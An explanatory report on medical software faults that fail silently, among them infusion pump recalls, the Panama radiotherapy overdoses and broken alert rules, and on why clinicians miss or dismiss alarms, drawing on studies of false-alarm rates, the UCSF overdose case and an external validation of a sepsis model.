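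Health Canada's *Plum Solo and Plum Duo Precision IV Pumps* gives the exact conditions under which the pumps fail to warn a nurse before a bolus, a single dose given quickly. The hospital has set both a maximum dose and soft limits on boluses of the drug, and the nurse programs a bolus that breaks a soft limit. Hard limits still work, but the pump doesn't show the pop-up that should appear before the nurse confirms the bolus. The warning icon is also missing from the confirmation screen and appears only on the delivery screen, once the bolus has started.

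When a nurse confirms a dose, a dose outside the soft limit looks the same as one inside it. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because no warning appeared has made an understandable omission error. The more mistakes a pump has flagged in the past, the more reasonable it is to assume that a dose is acceptable when no warning appears.

ICU Medical found the fault through its own testing. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) lists 13,613 Plum Solo pumps and attributes the fault to a software design change, which suggests that an earlier design did not have it. While ICU Medical works on an update, clinicians are supposed to look for a soft-limit icon beside the dose field on the programming screen. The icon is a weak substitute for a pop-up, because a nurse who has made a mistake without noticing has no particular reason to look for it, whereas a pop-up would interrupt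 them.

The same software versions have a second fault. Health Canada's *Plum™ Precision IV Pumps* warns that in one scenario the volume left to infuse does not count down on the screen, and the pump may deliver up to twice the intended volume. This fault is visible on the screen, but to notice it a nurse has to look twice and remember the first number.

An older fault in Baxter's Spectrum pumps was more serious. The pump sounds an alarm when it detects an upstream occlusion, a blockage between the bag and the pump, such as a closed clamp or a kinked tube. The nurse then adjusts the line and restarts the infusion, but if the nurse has not fully cleared the blockage, the alarm may not sound again. IVTeam's *Baxter infusion pump recall reported by FDA* quotes an explanation that the pump adjusts its occlusion detection after the user acknowledges the first alarm, and that the change lasts for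 the rest of that infusion. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Baxter SIGMA Spectrum* (2022) warns that the pump may then appear to infuse normally while delivering too little or nothing.

The later silence is more convincing because an alarm came first. The nurse heard the warning and acted on it, and then it stopped, as it would after a successful repair.

Baxter began the recall in December 2021. The FDA's *Baxter recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library (Version 8)* covers 277,450 pumps in the United States, from as far back as February 2015. MedTech Dive (2022) reported that Baxter had received reports of 51 serious injuries and three deaths over five years, which the FDA describes as potentially associated with the fault. An adverse event report does not establish a cause, and a patient who needs a continuous infusion of a critical drug may deteriorate for other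 reasons. For the same reason, some cases may have gone unreported, since staff who saw a normal screen had little reason to suspect the pump.

Baxter's first software repair caused the opposite problem: after hospitals installed it, the pumps gave false alarms for blockages that did not exist, according to the FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library*. Baxter received 131 complaints and reports of three serious injuries. In June 2023 it arranged to return the affected pumps to the previous version, which could miss a repeated blockage. The FDA told hospitals with those pumps to resume the earlier precautions.

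The FDA (2025) cleared a revised Spectrum IQ on 28 July, three and a half years after Baxter's first letter. The revised pump has software and labelling changes meant to address both recalls. The clearance covers only the Spectrum IQ, one of the two recalled models. It allowed Baxter to market the revised pump but did not by itself change any pump already on a ward.

### Input that the software accepts and gets wrong

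Between August 2000 and March 2001, the Instituto Oncológico Nacional in Panama overexposed 28 radiotherapy patients, most of them to about twice the prescribed dose. The treatment machine worked correctly throughout, keeping the beam on for as long as the staff set. The staff took that time from treatment planning software made by Multidata.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of doctors and physicists. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) traces the overdoses to the way physicists entered shielding blocks, pieces of material that protect healthy tissue by blocking part of the beam. To enter a block, a physicist traced its outline on an electronic tablet and typed in the share of radiation that gets through it, here 5%. The program then worked out the dose rate inside the patient and, from that, the treatment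 time:

time = prescribed dose ÷ calculated dose rate

Suppose a tumour needs 1 gray (100 rads) from one beam direction and the true dose rate is 1 gray per minute, so the correct treatment time is one minute. If the program calculates a rate of 0.5 gray per minute, it gives a time of two minutes, and the patient receives 2 grays.

The program accepted at most four blocks per beam direction when it drew a dose map. For some patients with cervical cancer, the doctors used five, and one doctor asked for dose maps of these treatments. At first the physicists entered four blocks and left out the smallest. They knew this made the treatment a few per cent too weak and accepted the error as a temporary measure.

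In August 2000 the physicists found what seemed a better solution: entering all the blocks as if they were one. They traced one loop along the blocks' inner edges, around the open middle of the beam, and a second along the outer edges. The program accepted this, and it was quicker, so they began using it for pelvic treatments with four blocks as well. But the program's result depended on the direction in which they drew the second loop.

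| How the physicist traced the blocks | Diagram on the screen | Treatment time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each block separately | Correct | Correct |
| As one block, loops in opposite directions | Correct | Essentially correct |
| As one block, both loops in the same direction | Correct | About double |

The IAEA team reproduced the error on the same software. When both loops ran in the same direction, the calculated dose at a depth of 10 cm fell by half. A single small block in one corner was enough to cause the error, and the size and shape of the blocked area made hardly any difference.

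The team did not work out what went wrong inside the program. Consultants from a Texas cancer hospital, who had visited in April, suspected that it was leaving out scattered radiation. Direction could matter if the program used a standard rule from computer geometry to decide whether a point is inside an outline. The rule counts how many times the line goes around the point, adding one for each clockwise turn and subtracting one for each anticlockwise turn. Two loops in opposite directions would cancel to zero in the middle of the beam, leaving the middle open, while two loops in the same direction would add up to two, so the middle would count as part of the block. Neither group confirmed that the Multidata program worked this way.

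The manual gave the four-block limit but no instructions for tracing. Another section stated that the calculation was the same whether an outline went clockwise or anticlockwise, so a physicist who had read it had good reason to think that direction didn't matter.

None of the hospital's several checks caught the error. Two physicists signed each patient's chart, but they checked only that the numbers had been copied correctly from the printout. Auditors tested the planning system in February 2001, during the overexposures, and found its doses accurate to within 2.1%, but they tested a beam with one block. The physicists had never written down the new method, and nobody told the auditors about it. The hospital had also had good results for years in a postal scheme that measured the machine's dose, most recently in August 2000.

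A hand calculation of the treatment time would have caught the error, because even a rough check can reveal a factor of two. The manual's disclaimer told users to verify results by independent means. The physicists had done this for typical treatments when they got the system in 1993, but they did not repeat it for the new method. The department was also stretched, treating patients on one machine from six in the morning until nine at night.

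In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had prolonged diarrhoea. They asked the physicists to review the treatment plans, but the physicists found nothing because they assumed the computer's figures were right. More patients fell ill in December, and the physicists found the problem in March. When the IAEA team arrived in May, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications.

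The physicists had made a use error, but the IAEA team also faulted the hospital for adopting a method without testing it, and the software for accepting the entry and drawing a reassuring picture. The program enforced its four-block limit but did not prevent users from working around it.

### Rules that stop working without anyone noticing

Record systems contain many small rules that produce alerts. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had one for amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In outline, the rule was:

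*If the patient takes drug number 40, and has taken it for at least a year, and has had no thyroid test in the past year, suggest a thyroid test.*

In November 2009, amiodarone's number in the system changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. For every patient who started the drug after that, the rule's first condition was false. The system reported no error because a false condition is a normal result, which the rule also gives for every patient who doesn't take amiodarone.

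Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed what followed. The number of alerts didn't change for the first year, because the rule ignored new patients until they had taken the drug for a year. Existing patients still had the old number in their records and continued to trigger alerts, so the total then declined slowly as they stopped taking the drug and new patients replaced them. In February 2013, the alert failed to appear when one of the researchers was demonstrating it, and the hospital fixed it the next day. The researchers estimated that the system had missed 9,774 of the expected 33,293 alerts.

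The researchers then plotted the daily output of all 201 active alerts and found another failure. An alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, as Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident. Both were blank, and the system always treated a blank condition as false. They estimated that 176,708 alerts were lost over 850 days. This is a count of alerts, not children, since one child's record could trigger the same alert several times in a visit.

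The fault left almost no trace. The log in which staff recorded changes had no entry for this rule after 2006, although somebody had removed the two conditions in 2011. A bug had also damaged the automatic log, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened.

Two other malfunctions at the hospital produced too many alerts, which people noticed at once. A software upgrade caused about 859,000 extra alerts in a few days, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram. In the other case, a database problem caused the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to heart patients who were already taking them. Users began complaining almost immediately, and the hospital fixed the problem after 19 days. The missing alerts had lasted for more than two years in one case and more than three in the other, because they didn't annoy anyone the way absurd alerts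 did. Four cases from one hospital can't establish a general rate, but the same reason would apply anywhere.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at American healthcare organisations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction of this kind. Eighteen had seen them after upgrades to the record software, and 18 after changes to codes or data fields. Doctors who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, but a later study found similar patterns across organisations and record systems (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*). *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases that involved how a patient takes a drug, some with false alerts and some with missing ones.

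A hospital can lose an output in this way even when every rule works. NHS hospitals are supposed to send a patient's family doctor (GP) a discharge summary within 24 hours of the patient leaving. The summary lists diagnoses, medication changes and anything the GP needs to do. *Workforce and patient safety*, an investigation by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes a hospital where one unit had failed to send several summaries over about a year. The hospital found out when a GP got in touch. It reviewed the affected summaries and found one patient who had come to harm and several who could have.

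The software had worked as the hospital had set it up. It required a member of staff to sign off each summary, but the unit had never clearly defined who did this or how, and the unit's process differed from that of the other wards. Hospital staff told HSSIB that their record systems did not help them know whether a summary had been sent, so they "assumed" it had.

HSSIB found few incidents in which the technology had failed to work as intended. That makes these faults harder to find, because an engineer who tests the software against its specification will conclude that it works. HSSIB's later review of its own investigations found that hospitals had unknowingly introduced new risks when they adapted record systems to local needs. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, found that hospitals had failed to send more than 700,000 patient documents.

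### Models that become less accurate

An engineer who reads the amiodarone rule can at least see the number 40. A model trained on examples, such as a neural network that analyzes scans, has no such line to inspect. It converts an image into a score through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the software flags the image if the score is above a cut-off. Any image in the right format produces a score, so an image from an unfamiliar scanner, or of a kind of patient who was rare in the training data, still produces an ordinary-looking number.

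Software can display an error message only for a condition it can detect, such as a missing file or a corrupted image. It would need the correct diagnosis to detect a wrong one, and the correct diagnosis may not be available until a biopsy weeks later, if at all.

A software fault can produce few noticeable signs, as this invented example shows. A hospital uses a model to flag collapsed lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 200 show the condition. The model finds 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. The hospital then buys a new X-ray machine with slightly different contrast, and the model now finds only 75% of the cases.

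| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 180 | 150 |
| Healthy scans flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Total flags per week | About 13 | About 12 |
| Collapsed lungs missed per year | 20 | 50 |

The number of missed cases has more than doubled, but the radiologists see only about one fewer flag per week, well within normal variation. A graph of daily output, which revealed the lead-testing fault in Boston, would probably not reveal this one.

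A change in the patient population can cause similar problems, even if the model is still as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In the original example, 180 of 670 flags are true, a positive predictive value of 27%. If the hospital starts using the same model in a clinic where only 50 of 10,000 patients have the condition, it will flag 45 true cases and about 498 healthy people, and the positive predictive value will fall to 8%. A new version of the model may also be more accurate on average but less accurate for one group of patients, while the screen looks the same as before.

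### What the operator could have seen

| Case | What the screen showed | Where there was a sign of the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ivenix 5.10.1, leading zeros | A frozen display and an alarm | On the pump, once it had failed |
| Ivenix 5.10.1, battery | A wrong charge reading | None before the shutdown |
| Ivenix 5.10.2 | Battery health of about 69% | The same value on several pumps, or on a new battery |
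| Plum, bolus | A normal confirmation screen | An icon on the screen before it, and again after the dose had started |
| Baxter Spectrum | A normal infusion | Few or no drops falling in the drip chamber |
| Panama | A correct diagram of the blocks | A hand calculation; later, the patients' symptoms |
| Amiodarone and lead alerts | No alert | A trial on test patients who should have triggered the alert; alert counts over months or years |
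| Discharge summaries | No clear sign of whether they had gone | The GP's inbox |
| Learned model after a change of scanner | An ordinary score | Confirmed diagnoses, compared with the scores |

The nurse at a Baxter pump had the best chance of catching a fault. Each drop is visible in the drip chamber, a clear tube under the bag that works independently of the software. Baxter's instructions told nurses to check it after starting an infusion, which takes a few seconds. The Panama physicists also had an independent check available, which took a few minutes per patient.

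Doctors at the Brigham who relied on an alert to tell them that a patient on amiodarone needed a thyroid test could not have noticed from the screen that the alert was failing to appear. Those who already knew the test was needed could order it without the alert. A researcher found the fault by trying the alert on test patients who should have triggered it, and the team found a fault in the lead-screening alert by plotting several years of alert counts. A drop in a machine-learning model's accuracy is also hard to see from single cases, because detecting it requires comparing many scores with confirmed diagnoses.

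In other cases, someone other than the software's user had the evidence. In Panama, doctors saw the symptoms while physicists ran the planning program, and it took them four months to connect the symptoms to the program. GPs told HSSIB that they had known of missing discharge summaries on several occasions but had not always told the hospital. They lacked the time to chase summaries, often didn't know whom to contact, and had seen nothing change when they reported problems before.

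## Why do clinicians miss, misread or dismiss alarms?

Some of the pumps recalled in recent years failed to give a warning when they should have. More often, the warning comes and nobody acts on it. In 2010 the press reported a patient's death at a prestigious American hospital. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*.

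Alarm fatigue is one of several reasons a warning can fail. Clinicians may also be unable to tell what an alarm means or how urgent it is. A doctor who has clicked through hundreds of on-screen alerts may click through an important one without taking it in. These problems need different remedies. Reducing the number of alarms, for example, doesn't make a coded message clearer.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

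Suppose a monitor checks patients 10,000 times, and a real emergency is under way in 20 of those checks. The monitor sounds an alarm for 99% of real emergencies (its sensitivity) and in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong (its false-positive rate).

true alarms = 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.05 = 499

positive predictive value = 19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 499) ≈ 3.8%

The monitor detects 99% of emergencies, but only about one alarm in 26 is real, because emergencies are rare and the monitor also sounds during 5% of uneventful checks. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would leave the positive predictive value below 4%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to about 17%. Yet manufacturers deliberately choose default settings that avoid missing true events, and staff often ignore the resulting alarms, according to Ruskin and Bliss (2019) in *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety*.

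Suppose a nurse hears one of these alarms while preparing a drug for another patient. Checking the alarm takes two minutes and has a 96% chance of achieving nothing, while the other patient certainly needs the drug. Finishing the drug first is often a reasonable choice, and experience reinforces it because the alarm usually didn't matter. Answering all 519 alarms would take more than 17 hours, but a nurse who ignored them all would miss all 20 emergencies.

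Whether a nurse can reasonably wait before responding to an alarm depends on what the alarm might mean. Spending two minutes on an alarm is well worthwhile for a 4% chance of cardiac arrest, but may not be for a 4% chance of a brief dip in oxygen. The nurse can only tell the difference if the alarm indicates which event is possible.

People adjust their behaviour to an alarm's reliability. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Ruskin and Bliss add that mistrust of unreliable alarms is more likely when people are busy, and that it can spread to similar devices. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that the nurses took longer to respond when they had been exposed to more non-actionable alarms in the previous two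 hours. The study was observational, so something else about those hours, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the delay.

### Counting the alarms

In the most detailed count, Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm from 77 adult intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for 31 days in March 2013. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would hear roughly 187 alarms from them.

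The researchers assessed only six types of heart-rhythm alarm that the hospital considered important enough to be audible. There were 12,671 of these, about 0.5% of all the alarms. Four nurse scientists judged each one against a written protocol, using all seven heart traces, any blood-pressure and oxygen waveforms, and the patient's record. For example, they counted an asystole alarm, which indicates that the heart has stopped, as true if arterial pressure had dropped to near zero at the same moment, and as false if any of the seven traces showed a heartbeat. Pairs of judges agreed on 95% of a random sample of 300 alarms.

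In the study, 88.8% of the alarms were false. One patient accounted for 45% of all the alarms. This patient's heartbeat produced only a small signal on most of the traces, and the software often failed to detect it, although the chest trace showed it clearly. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

The false alarm rate varied widely by type of alarm. For ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, 96.7% of alarms were false, compared with 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment. A nurse who had learned from alarms in general to distrust them all would usually be wrong about ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous type.

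A true alarm may still require no treatment. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, after leaving out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 alarms were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

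Many of the other alarms had ordinary causes. Movements such as brushing teeth can look like a lethal rhythm on most of the traces. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that the staff already knew about, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, at or above the hospital's default upper limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

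When Newsday reported the study, it applied the 89% figure to all 1.1 million heart-rhythm alarms, about 90 times as many as the nurses had judged.

The UCSF count is more than 13 years old and covers one hospital and one make of monitor. A far larger count, of infusion pump alarms, appeared in March 2026. Armistead, Giuliano and colleagues analysed more than 65 million alarms from 62 million infusions at 107 American hospitals over two years, according to the abstract in IVTeam's *Over 65 million infusion pump alarms analyzed*. That is slightly more than one alarm per infusion.

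The pump study sorted alarms by type and by drug, so its total measures how often pumps interrupt people rather than how often the alarms are false. Cancer drugs produced a high percentage of alarms for air in the line, while heparin and related drugs produced more alarms for blockages on the patient's side of the pump. These patterns could help hospitals decide where to start. For example, a hospital could try to prevent the air bubbles without changing any alarm settings.

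### Where "72–99% false" comes from

Articles about alarm fatigue often give a range for the share of alarms that are false. For example, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why alarm fatigue is dangerous for nurses and patients* says staff miss alarms because "72-99% of them are false". The range appears in a 2013 review by Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk. Its two ends match the results of two earlier studies that measured different things.

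The lower figure matches a 1999 study by Chambrin, Ravaux and colleagues, *Multicentric study of monitoring alarms in the adult intensive care unit (ICU)*. Nurses observed 131 patients in five French intensive-care units and recorded 3,188 alarms. The researchers counted an alarm as true if someone acted on it and false if nobody did, and 2,308 alarms (72%) were false. An alarm for a loose sensor was therefore true if a nurse repositioned the sensor, while one for a real rise in airway pressure was false if nobody acted because the patient was only coughing. An alarm for a real emergency would also count as false if everyone ignored it, so this definition can't show whether staff were right to ignore an alarm.

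The upper figure matches *ALARMED*, a 2006 pilot study by Atzema and colleagues, in which 99.4% of alarms were erroneous among stable patients with chest pain in a single emergency department. Stable patients have few dangerous rhythms to detect, so nearly all of their alarms will be false even with a good monitor.

The reported rate of false alarms depends heavily on how "false" is defined. In Lawless's *Crying wolf* (1994), a study of a children's intensive-care unit, staff recorded 2,176 alarms and classed 68% as false. Another 26.5% came from staff handling the patient or the equipment, and only 5.5% led to a change in treatment. A later author can therefore cite the study for 68% false alarms or for 94.5% that did not change treatment.

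| Study | Patients | What put an alarm in the count | Share of alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawless | Children in intensive care | Staff recorded it as false | 68% |
| Lawless | The same children | It did not change treatment | 94.5% |
| Chambrin and colleagues | Adults on ventilators | Nobody acted on it | 72% |
| *ALARMED* | Stable emergency patients with chest pain | It was erroneous | 99.4% |
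| Drew and colleagues | Adults in intensive care | The heart rhythm it named was not there | 88.8% of six selected types |

"Non-actionable" is a broader term than "false". The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, has defined it since a 2020 amendment. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse a patient's deterioration. An alarm that correctly detects a five-second burst of fast heartbeats is therefore non-actionable but not false. The same paper reports that under 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. A review described in *Most Alarms Are Not Clinically Relevant*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN), found that most studies put the clinically relevant share at 5% to 13%, though definitions were inconsistent.

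*Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) describes 80% to 99% of heart-monitor alarms as "false or clinically insignificant". The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because better software can remove alarms for rhythms that aren't there, but removing alarms for real, harmless events requires someone to decide that staff don't need to know about them.

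### Alarms that are hard to understand

IEC 60601-1-8 gives alarms a high, medium or low priority, depending on how badly and how soon the patient could be hurt if nobody responds.

| Possible harm | Begins immediately | Begins soon | Begins later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death or permanent injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

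A high-priority alarm sounds a burst of ten pulses and flashes a red light. A medium-priority alarm sounds three pulses and flashes a yellow light. A low-priority alarm shows a steady light and sounds one or two pulses or none. Ruskin and Bliss point out that the standard does not address oversensitive sensors, so a monitor could comply fully and still produce the 499 false alarms in the example above.

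Hospitals can also change the priorities. The manufacturer of the UCSF monitors had assigned its most urgent sound to a run of three to five abnormal beats, but the hospital had reduced this to a single beep. For another rhythm, which needs no treatment, the manufacturer had chosen a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible. A nurse who moves between hospitals may therefore hear different sounds for the same event.

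Staff often can't identify an alarm by ear. Chambrin and colleagues cite a study in which experienced nurses recognised only 38% of vital alarms from the sound. The 2006 edition of the standard included short melodies for different kinds of problem, but nurses found them hard to learn and easy to confuse. The 2020 amendment instead recommends auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble what they represent, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem.

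One alarm can also make another inaudible, an effect called masking. A loud tone makes the ear less sensitive to quieter tones, especially those close to it in pitch. Bolton and colleagues confirmed in a 2020 experiment that masking can happen with sounds that comply with the 2006 standard. Someone who misses a masked alarm has not ignored it, so training them to be more attentive won't help. Making every alarm louder won't help either, because the masking sound gets louder too. Ruskin and Bliss describe an experiment in which doctors could still distinguish alarms that were 11 decibels quieter than the background noise, which suggests that hospitals could turn some alarms down.

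An on-screen message can be as obscure as an alarm sound. The Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" is an extreme case, but the UCSF monitors had similar messages. "Lead I Fail" means the nurse should check the electrodes on the right and left arms, while "Lead V Fail" means any of the five electrodes could be at fault. Drew and colleagues write that few nurses know what to check for Lead I, and suggest that the monitor name the faulty electrode.

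A false alarm can also look real on the screen. The UCSF monitors recorded seven heart traces but displayed only two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one trace showed a normal heartbeat, and often that trace wasn't displayed. When it wasn't, a nurse checking the screen would have seen what looked like a life-threatening rhythm, and would have had to print all seven traces to find the normal one.

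Philips, a large manufacturer of patient monitors, recently redesigned its alarm sounds with the help of anaesthesia staff from seven countries. The company softened the low-priority sound, gave the medium-priority one a more distinctive pitch and rhythm, and made the high-priority one less shrill. It did not change what sets off an alarm. *Anesthesia Providers' Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System* (Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of staff at University Hospital Zurich about the sounds, one before the change and one after. Ninety people answered the first survey, and 77 of them also answered the second.

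When staff described how they felt about the alarm sounds, the share of comments expressing a positive emotion rose from 26.6% before the redesign to 51.7% after it. But the share complaining that the alarms worked poorly also rose, from 11.5% to 22.5%. Of the comments on what staff would change, 32.1% asked for sounds that were easier to tell apart, up from 9.8%. Before the redesign, staff had mostly confused medium and high priority. Afterwards they had more trouble telling low from medium, which is probably less dangerous.

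The study collected opinions and did not test whether anyone identified the new alarms faster or more accurately. It had no control group, and several of the researchers receive money from Philips for other products, though none has a financial interest in the sounds. Still, the result suggests that a sound can become more pleasant without becoming more informative, and pleasantness was much of what the staff had asked for. In about one in ten comments on what they expected from an alarm, people asked for it to identify the problem. But Gasciauskaite and colleagues note that nobody suggested a new way for a sound to do this, and argue that people tend to ask for better versions of what they already know.

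### The overdose that two people approved

In July 2013, four months after the alarm count at UCSF, a nurse at the university's children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, interviewed the people involved and told the story in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

The boy had a rare genetic disease that made him prone to infections, and he was in hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient that doctors use to calculate the dose. He weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital required doctors to prescribe by weight for children under 40 kg. The doctor therefore ordered 5 mg per kilogram:

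5 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 193 mg

No tablet contains 193 mg. The difference from 160 mg was more than 5%, so hospital policy did not allow the pharmacist simply to round the dose. He sent the doctor a message asking her to reorder it as 160 mg. She opened the order again and typed 160, but the dose field was still set to milligrams per kilogram:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

This dose is 38.6 tablets, which the system rounded to 38½. The doctor dismissed an overdose alert. Colleagues had told her most alerts were not worth reading, and she believed she was entering the dose the pharmacist had just requested. The pharmacist also got an alert, but he was busy and expecting a corrected order for 160 mg, so he approved the order.

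At the time, UCSF pharmacists were receiving alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month. The alert for a 39-fold overdose looked much like one for a trivial excess. The hospital could have set the software to block extreme doses but had decided against it because some patients had rare diseases or were in research studies that called for unusual doses.

The order then went to a dispensing robot, which picked and packaged the 38½ tablets. A technician filling it by hand would have had to count them out, and might well have questioned the order.

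The nurse who received the package normally worked in intensive care and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. She thought the number of tablets was strange, but a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she knew that the hospital treated patients with unusual conditions. She scanned the bar code, and the computer confirmed that she had the right drug and dose. The check only compared the tablets with the order, so it could not detect a mistake in the order itself. The boy, who was used to taking a lot of medicine, swallowed all the tablets. Some hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. Staff resuscitated him, and he recovered.

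The alert was correct, appeared at the right moment and reached two people who could have stopped the overdose. It failed partly because staff had learned to dismiss alerts, but each person also had a reason to trust someone else's work. Wachter's account doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The nurse's decision is a clearer case of automation bias, since she had evidence against the dose in her hand but trusted the bar-code check instead. Clinicians have shown the same habit of dismissing alerts with newer software. In Kenya, they at first left many of an AI tool's red alerts unresolved.

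### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

The monitor in the worked example was good at finding emergencies, but an alert can be a burden and also miss most of what it is supposed to find. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test on patients whose data Epic had not used to build it. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

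| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

At a cut-off within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%). Its positive predictive value was 12%. It was also little help with the cases that doctors were handling badly, because only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

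A doctor who learned to dismiss these alerts would have lost less than the nurse in the worked example, because the alerts found so few of the cases. Trusting them, however, might have led a doctor to assume that a patient without an alert didn't have sepsis.

Those figures describe an old version of the model. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled it, changing the data it used and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore don't measure how well the current version works, but they are a good reason for a hospital to test it locally.

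A later Michigan study, published in 2024, tested the old version on patients treated between 2018 and 2020. When the study used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model gave the higher score to the patient who went on to develop it in 62% of comparisons with a patient who did not. When it used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection, the figure was 53%, barely better than chance. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected an infection, a problem that better accuracy figures could conceal. An alert that follows the doctor's suspicion adds to the number of alerts without giving the doctor any new information.

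### Do fewer alarms make patients safer?

Hospitals can reduce alarms quite easily, for example by delaying each alarm briefly so that it doesn't sound if the reading soon returns to normal. Ruskin and Bliss describe a study in which short delays for readings just outside the limit cut false alarms by 74%. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could cut alarms by 70%. But that estimate came from replaying old recordings, which can't show how the longer wait would affect patients.

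The right delay depends on the condition. If the UCSF monitors had waited 10 seconds before sounding the alarm for ventricular tachycardia, they would have silenced 85% of the true alarms but none of those for the 12 long episodes. A 30-second delay would have silenced still more, but all 12 of those episodes were cardiac arrests, and staff would have learned of each one 30 seconds late. Drew and colleagues call this "too extreme".

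An alarm that stops by itself may still have been necessary. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 67% of the unit's lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them. The monitor's log could not show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had turned up the oxygen.

Counting alarms is also a poor way to detect harm from a delay. In the worked example, a delay that cut false alarms by 74% would reduce them from 499 to about 130 and raise the positive predictive value to 13.2%. If it also silenced the alarm for one of the 20 emergencies, the value would be 12.7%. A hospital that tracked only these figures would consider the delay a success in both cases.

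Another method is to set limits for each patient. One study that adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% reduced non-actionable alarms by 43% "without compromising patient safety", according to the review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*. But staff have to make these adjustments, and alarm fatigue is one reason nurses don't, according to Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. At UCSF, staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients who had pacemakers. Drew and colleagues want the monitor to suggest new limits when the same alarm keeps repeating, and to suggest restoring the old ones when the patient improves. Without the second prompt, a limit set for a patient's fast heartbeat may hide a new problem later.

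Hospitals can also silence an alarm entirely, and the best candidates are alarms for events that nobody treats. The most common alarm in the UCSF count, with 854,901 occurrences, was for premature beats. Monitors had this alarm because doctors in the 1960s treated such beats with drugs, but a 1989 trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. UCSF already showed these alarms as silent messages. After the count, it also silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which had sounded more than 4,000 times in the month without being associated with any cardiac arrests.

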